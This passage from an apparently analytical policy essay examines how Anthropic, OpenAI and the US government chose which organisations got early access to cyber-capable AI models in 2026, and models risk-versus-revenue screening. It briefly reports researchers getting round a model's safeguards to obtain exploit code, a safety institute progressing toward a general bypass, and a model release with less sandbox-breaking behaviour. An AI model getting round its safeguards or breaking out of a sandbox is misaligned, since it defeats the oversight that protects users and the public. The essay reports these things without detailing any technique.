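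Anthropic seems to have recognised that its method of selection could not last. When it announced the expansion in June, it predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. A week later, it said it would keep adding Glasswing partners "in consultation with the US government" and was planning a programme that would let cybersecurity organisations apply "in a more systematic manner".

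### The executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on the day Anthropic announced the Glasswing expansion. The order gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it.

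Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer that takes part can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access. The stated aims of this joint selection are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cyber security of critical infrastructure.

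The order does not define "trusted partners", as the law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. It also gives no criteria for choosing them. A developer may have to ask whether its model is covered, because the tests are classified. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so an organisation that failed to become a trusted partner could not use the order to demand a reason.

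Under one clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises officials to require a licence or any other approval before a developer releases a model. The government used a different power ten days later.

### The June directive

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States.

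Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic can apply its ownership rule using company records, but checking each user's citizenship requires much more information, which it did not have for a product it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

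The directive did not detail the government's concern. Anthropic later explained that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon, whose research had led to the suspension, was an investor in Anthropic, a seller of its models and a Glasswing partner. Nothing Anthropic has published suggests that Amazon asked for the suspension, and the two companies worked together on the response.

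Anthropic disputed that the finding justified the order. The other models it tested, including less capable ones and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and all of them could reproduce the demonstration. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, likewise found no risk beyond what other public models already posed. He said almost nobody in the industry believed the action had a factual basis, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Stamos works for an AI security company, and the government never published its evidence, so outsiders have mostly heard the case against the order.

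The directive also had uneven effects because it did not cover Mythos Preview. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early partners kept using the preview, including Cisco and the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos. Yet Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as comparable to the preview or only somewhat stronger in most cases. If the directive aimed to keep such capabilities from risky users, it is odd that partners could keep one version and lose the other. Constantin concluded that access depended on the wording of the export rule rather than on merit.

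Constantin reported that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was also cut off after the directive. Anthropic had invited it to join Glasswing at the start of June, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Expands Restricted Mythos Access to Roughly 150–200 Organizations*. A public agency responsible for defending European networks seems an unlikely source of misuse. A rule based on nationality would explain its exclusion, which is therefore weak evidence of how risky either Anthropic or the US government thought ENISA was.

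The government relaxed the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations (more than 100, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter from that day in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model, including for "deemed exports", meaning the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States.

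By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, and to share information about serious ways to bypass them. Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on Mythos 5 access for other Glasswing partners, both American and foreign.

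### GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on the same day that the government let some organisations back into Mythos 5. The government had asked OpenAI to begin with a limited preview. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes giving access to a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The Associated Press put the number at roughly 20. OpenAI did not name them or explain how it chose them.

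It is not clear who had the final say. OpenAI's wording could mean that it chose the partners and then passed on their names, but other accounts describe a stronger role for the government. Park's *The Federal Gate* quotes a staff memo in which chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, gave the same account. The memo is probably more reliable, because Altman had good reason to describe the arrangement accurately to employees who would carry it out. But there is no public record of the government rejecting anyone, and OpenAI may have proposed only partners that it expected officials to accept.

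OpenAI also gave its own reason for the phased release. It had concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the new models, did not reach its "Critical" threshold for cyber risk, because in tests on two web browsers the model found flaws but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. But OpenAI acknowledged that its tests could not cover every way of using the model or combining it with other tools. It might therefore have wanted a preview even without the government's request, though probably a wider one, since it complained that the process kept its best tools from people who needed them.

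The preview lasted less than two weeks. OpenAI began a general release on 9 July, after the administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026).

### Gold Eagle

The June executive order called for a clearinghouse for software flaws, and the White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle. According to the White House (2026), Gold Eagle will receive reports of flaws, decide which are most urgent, and coordinate scanning and repairs across government and industry. The announcement did not mention approving access to AI models. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) said it was unclear how private companies would join.

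CNBC reported a much larger role. One anonymous source said Gold Eagle would have the White House decide which companies could use new models. According to one person, future rollouts would need explicit government approval of the partners, which left the future of Glasswing and of Daybreak, OpenAI's cyber programme, in doubt. Other reports repeated the story, including *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), but they relied on CNBC's sources and did not confirm it independently.

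A White House official denied that the White House approves AI releases. The official told CNBC that any testing or meetings were voluntary and that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

The denial is hard to reconcile with what Lutnick posted in June, when the controls on Anthropic's models ended. He said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Both statements could be true in a narrow sense, because the export directive was legally binding while it lasted, whereas the framework under the executive order is voluntary. But OpenAI received its request while Anthropic's best models were still offline, and a company in that position might reasonably treat a request as an instruction.

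The official denial therefore shows only that the government does not claim a general power to approve releases. It is unclear whether the government could keep a particular organisation off a partner list if the developer disagreed, because no such disagreement has become public.

### The trusted partner list

The administration finalised its voluntary framework in August, but CBS News reported on 10 September that it was still not public. The executive order made joint selection of partners part of the framework, so outsiders could not look up how officials were supposed to choose them.

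Nobody outside the administration, including companies that wanted to become partners, could explain the rules for joining the trusted partner programme. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as one of the most sought-after in corporate America, because it gave companies access to the most advanced models before the public.

A company with early access can fix its software sooner and may also build products on the model before its competitors. Access is therefore commercially valuable to partners, regardless of what the developer earns from it. This makes written selection rules more important, and makes it harder to trust that officials and developers choose partners purely on security grounds.

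Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that keeping the framework secret favours large developers, who saw it in advance and can prepare for it. Most open-source developers were left out of the preview. Groups on the left and right called for the framework to be published. The government has good reason to keep its tests classified, since someone could use them to hide a model's capabilities or learn which attacks officials fear most. Publishing the rules for choosing partners, such as whether a company must be American or operate critical infrastructure, would reveal much less.

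The US government also influenced which foreign testers could see new models. Mint, citing Politico, reported that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the UK's AI Security Institute until US officials had tested them. A US official said the administration wanted to make American systems secure before partners got access. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to a set of US organisations. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

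The institute differs from an ordinary customer because it looks for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in safeguards. In a brief period of testing, it had made progress towards a general method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Excluding such a tester may reduce the chance of a leak, but it increases the chance that a weakness goes unnoticed. The exclusion did not last, and the institute was among the outside bodies that tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

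### Should the government help to choose?

Supporters of government involvement can point to the harm one badly chosen partner could do. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. US officials argue that early access lets them identify threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before a model becomes widely available. The government may also know things about an applicant that no developer could find out, for example that a respectable-looking company is a front for a foreign intelligence service.

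Officials also do not earn money when a partner uses a model, so they may be less tempted to overlook the risks of a big customer. But they have interests other than limiting misuse. A government may prefer domestic companies, reward political allies or want to keep a useful capability from other countries.

Altman thought extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. It is useful to separate the two tasks because they need different evidence. Testers can establish what a model can do by using it, and another laboratory can repeat their work. To decide whether a particular company should have the model, officials have to judge that company, perhaps with secret information that it cannot see or answer. Altman also had a commercial interest in choosing his own customers,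 but the tasks need different evidence regardless of his motives.

Anthropic accepted more government authority than Altman did. In its statement on the directive, it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process set out in law and based on technical facts, but argued that the June action did not meet that standard.

Another objection is that restricting American models does little good if attackers can get similar models elsewhere. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, according to CNBC. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, warned that other countries would not follow American rules "if we bog ourselves down". This objection is strongest against long delays. Even a few weeks can help if defenders use them to fix the most serious flaws, and the restrictions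 on GPT-5.6 ended sooner than that. The objection also depends on whether the rival model is as good at cyberattacks, which a comparison of general performance cannot show.

### Who can use Mythos 5.2?

Access has widened considerably since April. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Enterprise customers could use Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and suggests repairs. Anthropic limits the risk by keeping these users from instructing the model directly, as it does with the products that members of its cyber programme build for customers.

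Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations in cyber security and biomedical research to apply through two verification programmes. The price had fallen to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Anthropic had charged for Mythos Preview. As of early December, people can use the model in four main ways:

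| Route | Who is eligible | Can users instruct the model directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Verification Program | Approved organisations, and approved individuals at the lowest tier | Yes, with safeguards that depend on the tier |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Approved organisations in biomedical research | Yes |
| Claude Security | Claude Enterprise customers, without joining the cyber programme | No, they receive flaws and suggested repairs |
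| Security services and products built by approved organisations | Those organisations' customers | No, they receive only specific outputs |

An independent researcher can therefore apply to use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work, whereas in April Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. Anthropic has also developed safeguards that differ by tier, so the change does not necessarily mean that it has become less careful. It has kept tightening its security rules too, and from 15 December even the lowest tier will require phishing-resistant login and no longer allow long-lived API keys.

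Organisations can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security if they have an Enterprise plan, a commercial condition that replaces the cyber programme's review of the customer. To prevent misuse, Anthropic relies on the limited output and on customers scanning only code they own. A list of flaws would still be useful to an attacker who managed to scan somebody else's code, so some risk remains that no one has assessed for each customer.

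The government's visible role is smaller than CNBC's sources predicted in July. Within the cyber programme, Anthropic describes joint review only for Specialized Access. It has also kept adding Glasswing members in collaboration with the government. None of this shows how officials choose the trusted partners who see a model before its release, because the verification programmes mostly cover access after release.

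### The Pentagon dispute

The US government has also been an Anthropic customer, but the company lost much of that business over limits on how the military could use its models. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. They later fell out because Anthropic would not allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

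In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a national security risk, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order and one version of the designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its speech. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second version, made under a different law, while it considered the case. The Associated Press reported in late June that the litigation was continuing.

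Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's contract and then insisted on restricting certain uses. The case therefore doesn't show how Anthropic assesses applicants, but it is rare public evidence that a developer kept a limit on use when doing so put a large contract at risk. Companies may behave differently when a dispute or a request for an exception is private.

The dispute also shows that refusing a powerful customer can put more than the contract at risk, because the designation threatened Anthropic's business with other companies that supply the military. A developer that has seen this may be more reluctant to refuse a government's request, whether about the government's own use of a model or about which partners should get access. No public evidence shows that the dispute caused the June directive, but the same administration was fighting Anthropic in court, using Mythos Preview as a Glasswing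 participant, and helping to decide who else could use Anthropic's models.

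## Why can't an outsider tell a risk decision from a revenue decision?

A developer that cared only about preventing misuse and one that cared mainly about revenue could both have picked many of Anthropic's first Glasswing partners. To tell them apart, an outsider needs to see decisions the two would make differently.

### Two rules for accepting customers

Suppose a developer gives each applicant two scores from 0 to 10, where r is the applicant's misuse risk and v is the revenue the developer expects from it. The developer accepts the applicant if

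r ≤ t + k·v

Here t is the highest risk the developer would accept from a customer who brought in no revenue, and k is the extra risk it would accept for each point of revenue. A developer that screens only for risk has k = 0.

Under rule 1, t = 5 and k = 0, so the developer accepts any customer with a risk of 5 or less. Under rule 2, t = 2 and k = 0.5, so the limit rises from 2 for a customer worth nothing to 7 for the most valuable customers.

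| Applicant | Risk (r) | Revenue (v) | Rule 1 (limit always 5) | Rule 2 (limit 2 + 0.5v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 | Accept | Accept (limit 6.5) |
| B | 3 | 8 | Accept | Accept (limit 6) |
| C | 4 | 1 | Accept | Refuse (limit 2.5) |
| D | 7 | 2 | Refuse | Refuse (limit 3) |
| E | 8 | 1 | Refuse | Refuse (limit 2.5) |
| F | 6 | 10 | Refuse | Accept (limit 7) |

If only A, B, D and E apply, both rules lead to the same decisions, so an outsider who read every application and knew every score still couldn't tell which rule the developer used. The rules differ only on C, a small, fairly safe applicant that rule 2 excludes, and F, a large, risky one that rule 2 lets in.

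An outsider can't see that difference from a list of partners. From all six applicants, the developer would select A, B and C under rule 1, and A, B and F under rule 2. Someone who sees A, B and F on a list has no reason to be suspicious unless they know that F's risk score is 6, and that score is in the developer's files. They also can't tell whether C was turned down or never applied.

The rules also agree about most applicants. Their limits are equal when v is 6, and rule 2 is stricter below that and more lenient above it. If applicants were spread evenly over every combination of risk and revenue, the rules would disagree about 13% of them: 9% would be small, safe applicants that only rule 1 accepts, and 4% would be large, risky ones that only rule 2 accepts. Rule 2 would accept 45% of applicants, so only about one in eleven of its customers would have failed under rule 1. Real applicants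 are not spread evenly, and other values of t and k would give other figures. But a developer could let revenue influence its decisions quite strongly and still have a customer list that looks mostly like a careful developer's.

### Why refusals are hard to see

In this example, more than two thirds of the disagreements are refusals, which outsiders rarely learn about. A rejected company may not want its own customers to know that a developer considered it too risky. Companies that complain publicly will usually describe themselves as harmless, and outsiders can't check their scores.

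Some programmes have no refusals to count. Anthropic invited the first Glasswing partners, so a company it considered but did not invite might never have known. Researchers who collected every rejection letter would miss these cases.

An organisation may also lack access because someone other than the developer opposed it. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, citing Bloomberg, reported that in spring 2026 the White House told Anthropic it opposed a plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos. Anthropic was apparently satisfied with those companies. An outsider who saw that one of them lacked access might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had found it too risky or not valuable enough.

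### Large customers can be easier to vet and more useful to help

Even if an outsider learned that a developer had refused C, this would not prove that revenue mattered. Staff can't observe an applicant's true risk, so they estimate it from evidence, and a listed company with audited accounts and a long public record supplies much more evidence than a two-person firm. A cautious reviewer might raise an applicant's risk score to account for what they could not check. If they added 2 points because of the limited evidence about C, its score would rise from 4 to 6, and they would refuse it under rule 1 without considering revenue.

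The quality of the evidence also depends on how a customer applies. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing for its share sale that its customer verification varies by access channel, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Two equally risky companies could therefore get different decisions because one applied directly and the other through a cloud platform.

Accepting F could have an innocent explanation as well. If F maintains software that hospitals and banks depend on, helping it might be worth some extra risk. To include this, give each applicant a score b for the public benefit of its access, and let m be the extra risk that the developer accepts for each point of benefit:

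r ≤ t + k·v + m·b

Suppose that the most valuable customers are also the ones who protect the most people, so that b equals v for every applicant. A developer swayed by money (k = 0.5, m = 0) would then make exactly the same decisions as a public-spirited one (k = 0, m = 0.5), and an outsider couldn't tell them apart, however many decisions they saw. In reality b and v differ for some applicants, and those are the ones worth studying. The maintainers of a free software component may protect millions of people and pay nothing, while a large retailer may pay a lot even though few others rely on its code.

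Project Glasswing includes the Linux Foundation and other non-profits, which suggests that Anthropic gave public benefit some weight. Revenue may also have influenced the decision.

Developers also have a technical reason to give big software companies early access. Schneier (2026), writing with David Lie in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, explained that language models perform best on material that resembles their training data, which includes major browsers, the Linux kernel and other widely used open-source code. Schneier and Lie called it sensible to give the vendors of such software early access, but they worried about medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banking software. A model on its own would probably do worse on these, but an attacker who knew the field well could make it much more effective. They therefore wanted access for academic researchers and specialists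 in such systems, many of whom would bring a developer little revenue. An outsider would learn more about a developer's motives from how it treats those applicants than from how it treats a large vendor such as Microsoft.

### Waters and Schneier on Mythos

Richard Waters of the Financial Times argued in *Anthropic's Mythos cyber scare signals the economics of AI scarcity* that nobody outside Anthropic could tell how much of the restriction on Mythos came from economic self-interest and how much from caution. Anthropic had not fully disclosed the test results behind its warning, so researchers struggled to validate them. AI companies were also short of computing capacity and were already choosing which services and customers to favour based on profit.

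Waters pointed out that restricting access can itself create commercial value. A software company that can call its products "Mythos-vetted" gains an advantage over rivals that can't, which makes access worth paying for. If such scarcity lasted, it could end the steady fall in AI model prices and raise developers' margins. The mystique around Mythos also helped counter the view that competing models are interchangeable, which is worrying for a company preparing to sell shares.

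These are reasons to think Anthropic could benefit from the restriction, but Waters did not claim to have found evidence that those benefits motivated it. Almost any safety measure that customers admire will benefit the company that takes it.

The security expert Bruce Schneier saw both publicity and real danger in the same announcement. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026), he called the launch "very much a PR play" and noted that it had worked. The security company Aisle had used older, cheaper, publicly available models to reproduce Anthropic's findings of flaws. But Schneier distinguished finding a flaw from turning it into an attack, and he accepted that the new models could write effective attacks without human help.

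In the essay with Lie a few days later, Schneier called the decision to hold the model back "evidence of seriousness", but they thought the public had too little information to judge it. For example, Anthropic reported 89% agreement between the model and security contractors on how severe flaws were, but did not disclose how often the model raised false alarms. A model that raises thousands of them would still need skilled people to sort through its output, making it less useful to an amateur attacker. They also objected to a private company deciding alone which critical infrastructure to defend first, whatever its reasons.

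Other commentators found the danger convincing. The programmer Simon Willison expected that the caution was justified this time, though he wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz. His *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) cited an Anthropic test on flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview produced working attacks 181 times, while the earlier Opus 4.6 had managed two in several hundred attempts. Maintainers of Linux and of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had separately noticed a surge in good AI-written reports of flaws. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, written after the public release of Fable 5, also accepted that the cautious roll-out was justified.

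Much of this debate is about t rather than k. A developer whose model can break into widely used software should set a low limit on risk (t), and the evidence from Firefox supports doing so. That evidence doesn't show whether the developer raises the limit for customers who pay more (k). Even if everything Anthropic has said about the danger of Mythos is true, it doesn't explain how Anthropic chose between two applicants.

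### Scarce computing capacity

Anthropic might also have restricted Mythos because it could not serve everyone who wanted it. Schneier told Waters that Anthropic was already straining to meet demand for its coding agent and would not have had the capacity for an unrestricted release. Nolan (2026) reports in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that Richard Whaling, lead researcher at the security start-up Charlemagne Labs, shared Anthropic's concerns about misuse but also thought it likely that the company lacked the chips to offer Mythos widely. Anthropic had implied that the model was many times larger than its Opus models.

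US officials had similar doubts. David Sacks and others believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic rejected this explanation. A spokesperson told Axios that "compute is not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026), and *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reported the company's position that its motive was purely safety.

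The spokesperson was responding to a report about adding companies to Project Glasswing. A developer can have room for another 70 companies and still be unable to serve the general public, so the denial does not settle why Anthropic held back a general release in April. In a later Bloomberg interview with Emily Chang, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said the company had planned for computing needs to grow tenfold in a year, or about 1.8-fold per quarter. Revenue then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Amodei denied that Anthropic had bought too little capacity by any reasonable standard, but thought it might take a month or two to get more.

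When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was largely due to greater confidence in its guardrails. Anthropic had confidentially filed paperwork for its share sale just over a week earlier. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a summary of the release by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. Better safeguards, a wish to impress investors and cheaper computing could all explain a public release at that point.

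Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, so it should take about as much computing power to run. If limited computing capacity had been the only problem, Anthropic would have had little reason to sell Fable 5 to everybody and restrict Mythos 5 to selected partners. Concern about misuse explains this difference much better. The difference is therefore good evidence that Anthropic restricts its models partly because of risk, though it doesn't show how revenue affects the choice of partners.

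When capacity is short, revenue can also influence which customers are selected without increasing the danger. Suppose a developer uses rule 1 but has room for only two customers. A, B and C all pass, and the developer picks A and B because they pay more. C is left out, but F still cannot get in. Keeping F out matters much more for preventing misuse than the exclusion of C, which mainly hurts C and the people it could have protected.

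### Keeping out rivals

A developer may also refuse a customer because the customer is a competitor. Axios reported that, at launch, Fable 5 passed certain requests about cyber security, biology, chemistry and distillation to the less capable Opus 4.8. Distillation is a misuse risk if it produces a capable copy without safeguards, but it is also a direct commercial threat. AIChief, a website about AI tools, argued that distillation wipes out leading developers' advantage from spending huge sums on scale. It also suggested that selective release helps them distinguish their products for large companies from what everyone else can buy.

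Fable 5 also had a limit on helping people develop advanced AI. Someone who used it to build their own AI could get answers from a weaker model instead. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard, and Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, in effect proposed a test of that reasoning. If the aim was to slow AI's improvement of itself, he argued, the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else kept access. The frontier would then stop advancing (Fortune, 2026).

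Howard's proposal would slow the leading developer, whereas Anthropic's limit slowed the companies behind it. A developer that believed it was more careful than its rivals might prefer Anthropic's kind of limit, because it would want the most careful company to stay ahead. The limit also protects that company's sales, so either concern about risk or concern about revenue could explain it.

Commercial interests can affect the risk score, r, as well as k, which is another weakness in the model. If staff count "might help a competitor" as a kind of risk, they could give a rival laboratory an 8 and refuse it under rule 1. The file would show a high risk score and a refusal, with no mention of revenue. An outsider would have to know what staff counted as risk before concluding anything from k.

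### The case for keeping criteria secret

Developers could remove some of this doubt by publishing exactly how they score applicants, but dishonest applicants could use the rules to pass. A company with a true risk score of 6 could work out which answers to change if it knew that the limit was 5 and how staff calculated the score. Companies have already got round Anthropic's country restrictions through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic responded by adding a 50% ownership threshold, but an owner could get below it by selling some shares, which is a reason to keep a vaguer test of control alongside it.

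Publishing a screening criterion is more dangerous when it is easy to fake. Anyone who knows what reviewers want to read can write a convincing statement of intended use, but earning credit for discovering a real software flaw takes skill and time, even for someone who knows that Anthropic will ask about it. Developers can therefore publish demanding evidence requirements more safely than the warning signs that make them suspect a false identity.

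Secrecy also causes problems for honest users. At first, Anthropic's Fable 5 switched users to a weaker model without telling them when they triggered its limit on AI development. That probably made the limit harder to evade, but researchers could not tell whether a poor answer came from the weaker model. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It made the switch visible and promised to give API users a reason. The limit applied to requests rather than customers, but refusing customers without explanation causes a similar problem.

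Security is a poor reason for hiding the role of revenue. Attackers gain nothing from learning that revenue plays no part in decisions. If it does play a part, disclosing this would tell attackers that they can improve their chances by spending more. That would give the developer a security reason for silence, but only because it had let revenue influence its screening. A developer can easily announce that revenue plays no part (k = 0), so the announcement would not be worth much without evidence.

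### Do costly acts show sincerity?

Developers sometimes point to money they have given up as evidence that they care about risk, on the reasoning that a company only pretending to care would not give up so much. Economists call this a costly signal. It works only if the act costs more than an insincere company would gain from it. A company indifferent to misuse would also give up $100 million if doing so brought in $150 million through publicity, later sales or political goodwill.

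Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic had given up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. When the company announced its ownership rule in September 2025, Tom's Hardware put the expected effect in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" in *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. Mugglehead, a business news site, attributed that estimate to an unnamed Anthropic executive.

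The two figures are compatible, but neither comes with a breakdown showing whether it covers one year or several, or whether it refers to existing accounts or to sales Anthropic expected to make later. Both also appear to describe revenue rather than profit. If Anthropic could sell the freed computing capacity to someone else, its real loss was smaller. To check the claim, an outsider would need billing records for the closed accounts and a way to tell how many of the customers came back through resellers.

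The company's total revenue at least gives a sense of scale. Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in 2025, according to figures from its share-sale filing that Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes from the Wall Street Journal. A loss of $200 million to $500 million would have been about 4% to 11% of that, which few companies would give up casually. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in $500 million roughly every three days, though its Chinese-linked customers might also have spent much more by then.

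Even if the full amount is correct, Anthropic could have made the decision for strategic reasons. Its stated reasons included preventing distillation and competition by Chinese firms, which might be worth more to it than the lost sales. Amodei described the policy as defending America's lead in AI even though this went against the company's "short-term interest", so the policy could still serve its long-term interest. He also cited the lost revenue during a dispute with the Pentagon, when Anthropic had a strong reason to show its loyalty to the United States. And because the rule excludes a whole category of owners, outsiders can learn little from it about how Anthropic weighs risk against revenue for the customers who remain.

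Outsiders know that Anthropic promised Glasswing participants up to $100 million in free usage credits, but not how much the participants used or what those credits cost Anthropic to supply. Nolan reported early estimates that Mythos could cost participants about five times as much as Opus. The further the list price exceeds the cost of running the model, the less a given amount of credit costs the developer.

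Businesses often give away a product so that customers will depend on it, and these customers were especially attractive. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of AI at Syracuse University, told Nolan that Project Glasswing was both a responsible initiative and good brand-building, because the approach "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world". Waters thought the credits might counter criticism of profiteering. The credits make it less likely that Anthropic wanted quick revenue from its partners, but an ordinary sales strategy would explain them about as well as concern for security would. They are also not evidence that anyone assessed the recipients' risk.

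The dispute with the Pentagon offers better evidence of motive, because Anthropic knew it might lose government business when it kept two limits on the use of its models. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei listed the government's threats, which included removing Anthropic from military systems and designating it a "supply chain risk", and still refused to drop the limits.

Its size is easier to examine too, although Anthropic described it differently to different audiences. On 5 March, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation did not affect the vast majority of customers. In a court filing days later, chief financial officer Krishna Rao estimated that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales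 harm reputation*. Hundreds of millions of dollars were at risk from Pentagon work alone.

Both statements could be true. Amodei was describing whom the designation legally covered, while Rao allowed for customers who might read it more broadly and leave. Anthropic also had an interest in keeping its customers calm and, as the plaintiff, in showing the court serious harm. Rao's estimate deserves more weight than a press statement because the government's lawyers could challenge it and a judge could punish a lie. But it was still a forecast, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly afterwards, though partly after a court had blocked some of the government's measures.

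Publicity is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon than it is for the credits. Anthropic may have won admirers by resisting, but it would have been reckless to risk billions of dollars for that alone. It might also have wanted to keep employees who would have objected to giving way, which would be a business reason too. The dispute is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic will risk revenue to defend certain limits on use, but it doesn't establish whether the company would turn away a profitable software company with a risk score of 6.

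Amodei has argued that withholding Mythos from the public hurt Anthropic commercially, according to a published summary of his Bloomberg interview. Measuring that loss would require an estimate of what Anthropic could have earned from a general release in April. If it lacked the capacity to serve many more customers, a general release might have earned it very little extra. The restriction also brought Anthropic publicity and closer ties with some of the world's largest technology companies. Anthropic may well have lost money overall, but outsiders cannot be sure that it did.

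Mowshowitz noticed a different emphasis in Anthropic's share-sale filing, which he thought played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and made it sound as much like a normal business as possible. Investors can sue over a misleading filing, so its factual claims are more reliable than those in a blog post. Its tone is harder to interpret, because a company has a reason to make its sacrifices look small when selling shares and large when seeking public trust.

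## What can outsiders learn without the developer's files?

Some evidence about customer screening becomes public even if the developer doesn't want it to. People occasionally get access they weren't meant to have, researchers can pose as customers, and insiders sometimes disclose what they know. The table lists these sources alongside the four claims that make up "we screen for misuse risk".

| Evidence | A policy exists | The policy is followed | The policy tracks real risk | Revenue does not override it |
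|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known failures | No help | Can refute it | Weak evidence | No help |
| Counts of banned accounts | No help | Little help | Little help without a denominator | No help |
| Test purchases | Reveal what staff ask for | Good evidence for applicants like the testers | Some evidence, if the testers vary in risk | Good evidence, if the testers vary only in apparent spending |
| Whistleblowers | Good evidence | Good evidence | Some evidence | Good evidence, if they saw the decision |
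| Court disclosure | Good evidence | Good evidence for the decisions in dispute | Some evidence | Good evidence, if the case turns on it |
| Journalists' sources | Good evidence, with documents | Evidence on single cases | Rarely any | Rarely any |

### The unauthorised use of Mythos

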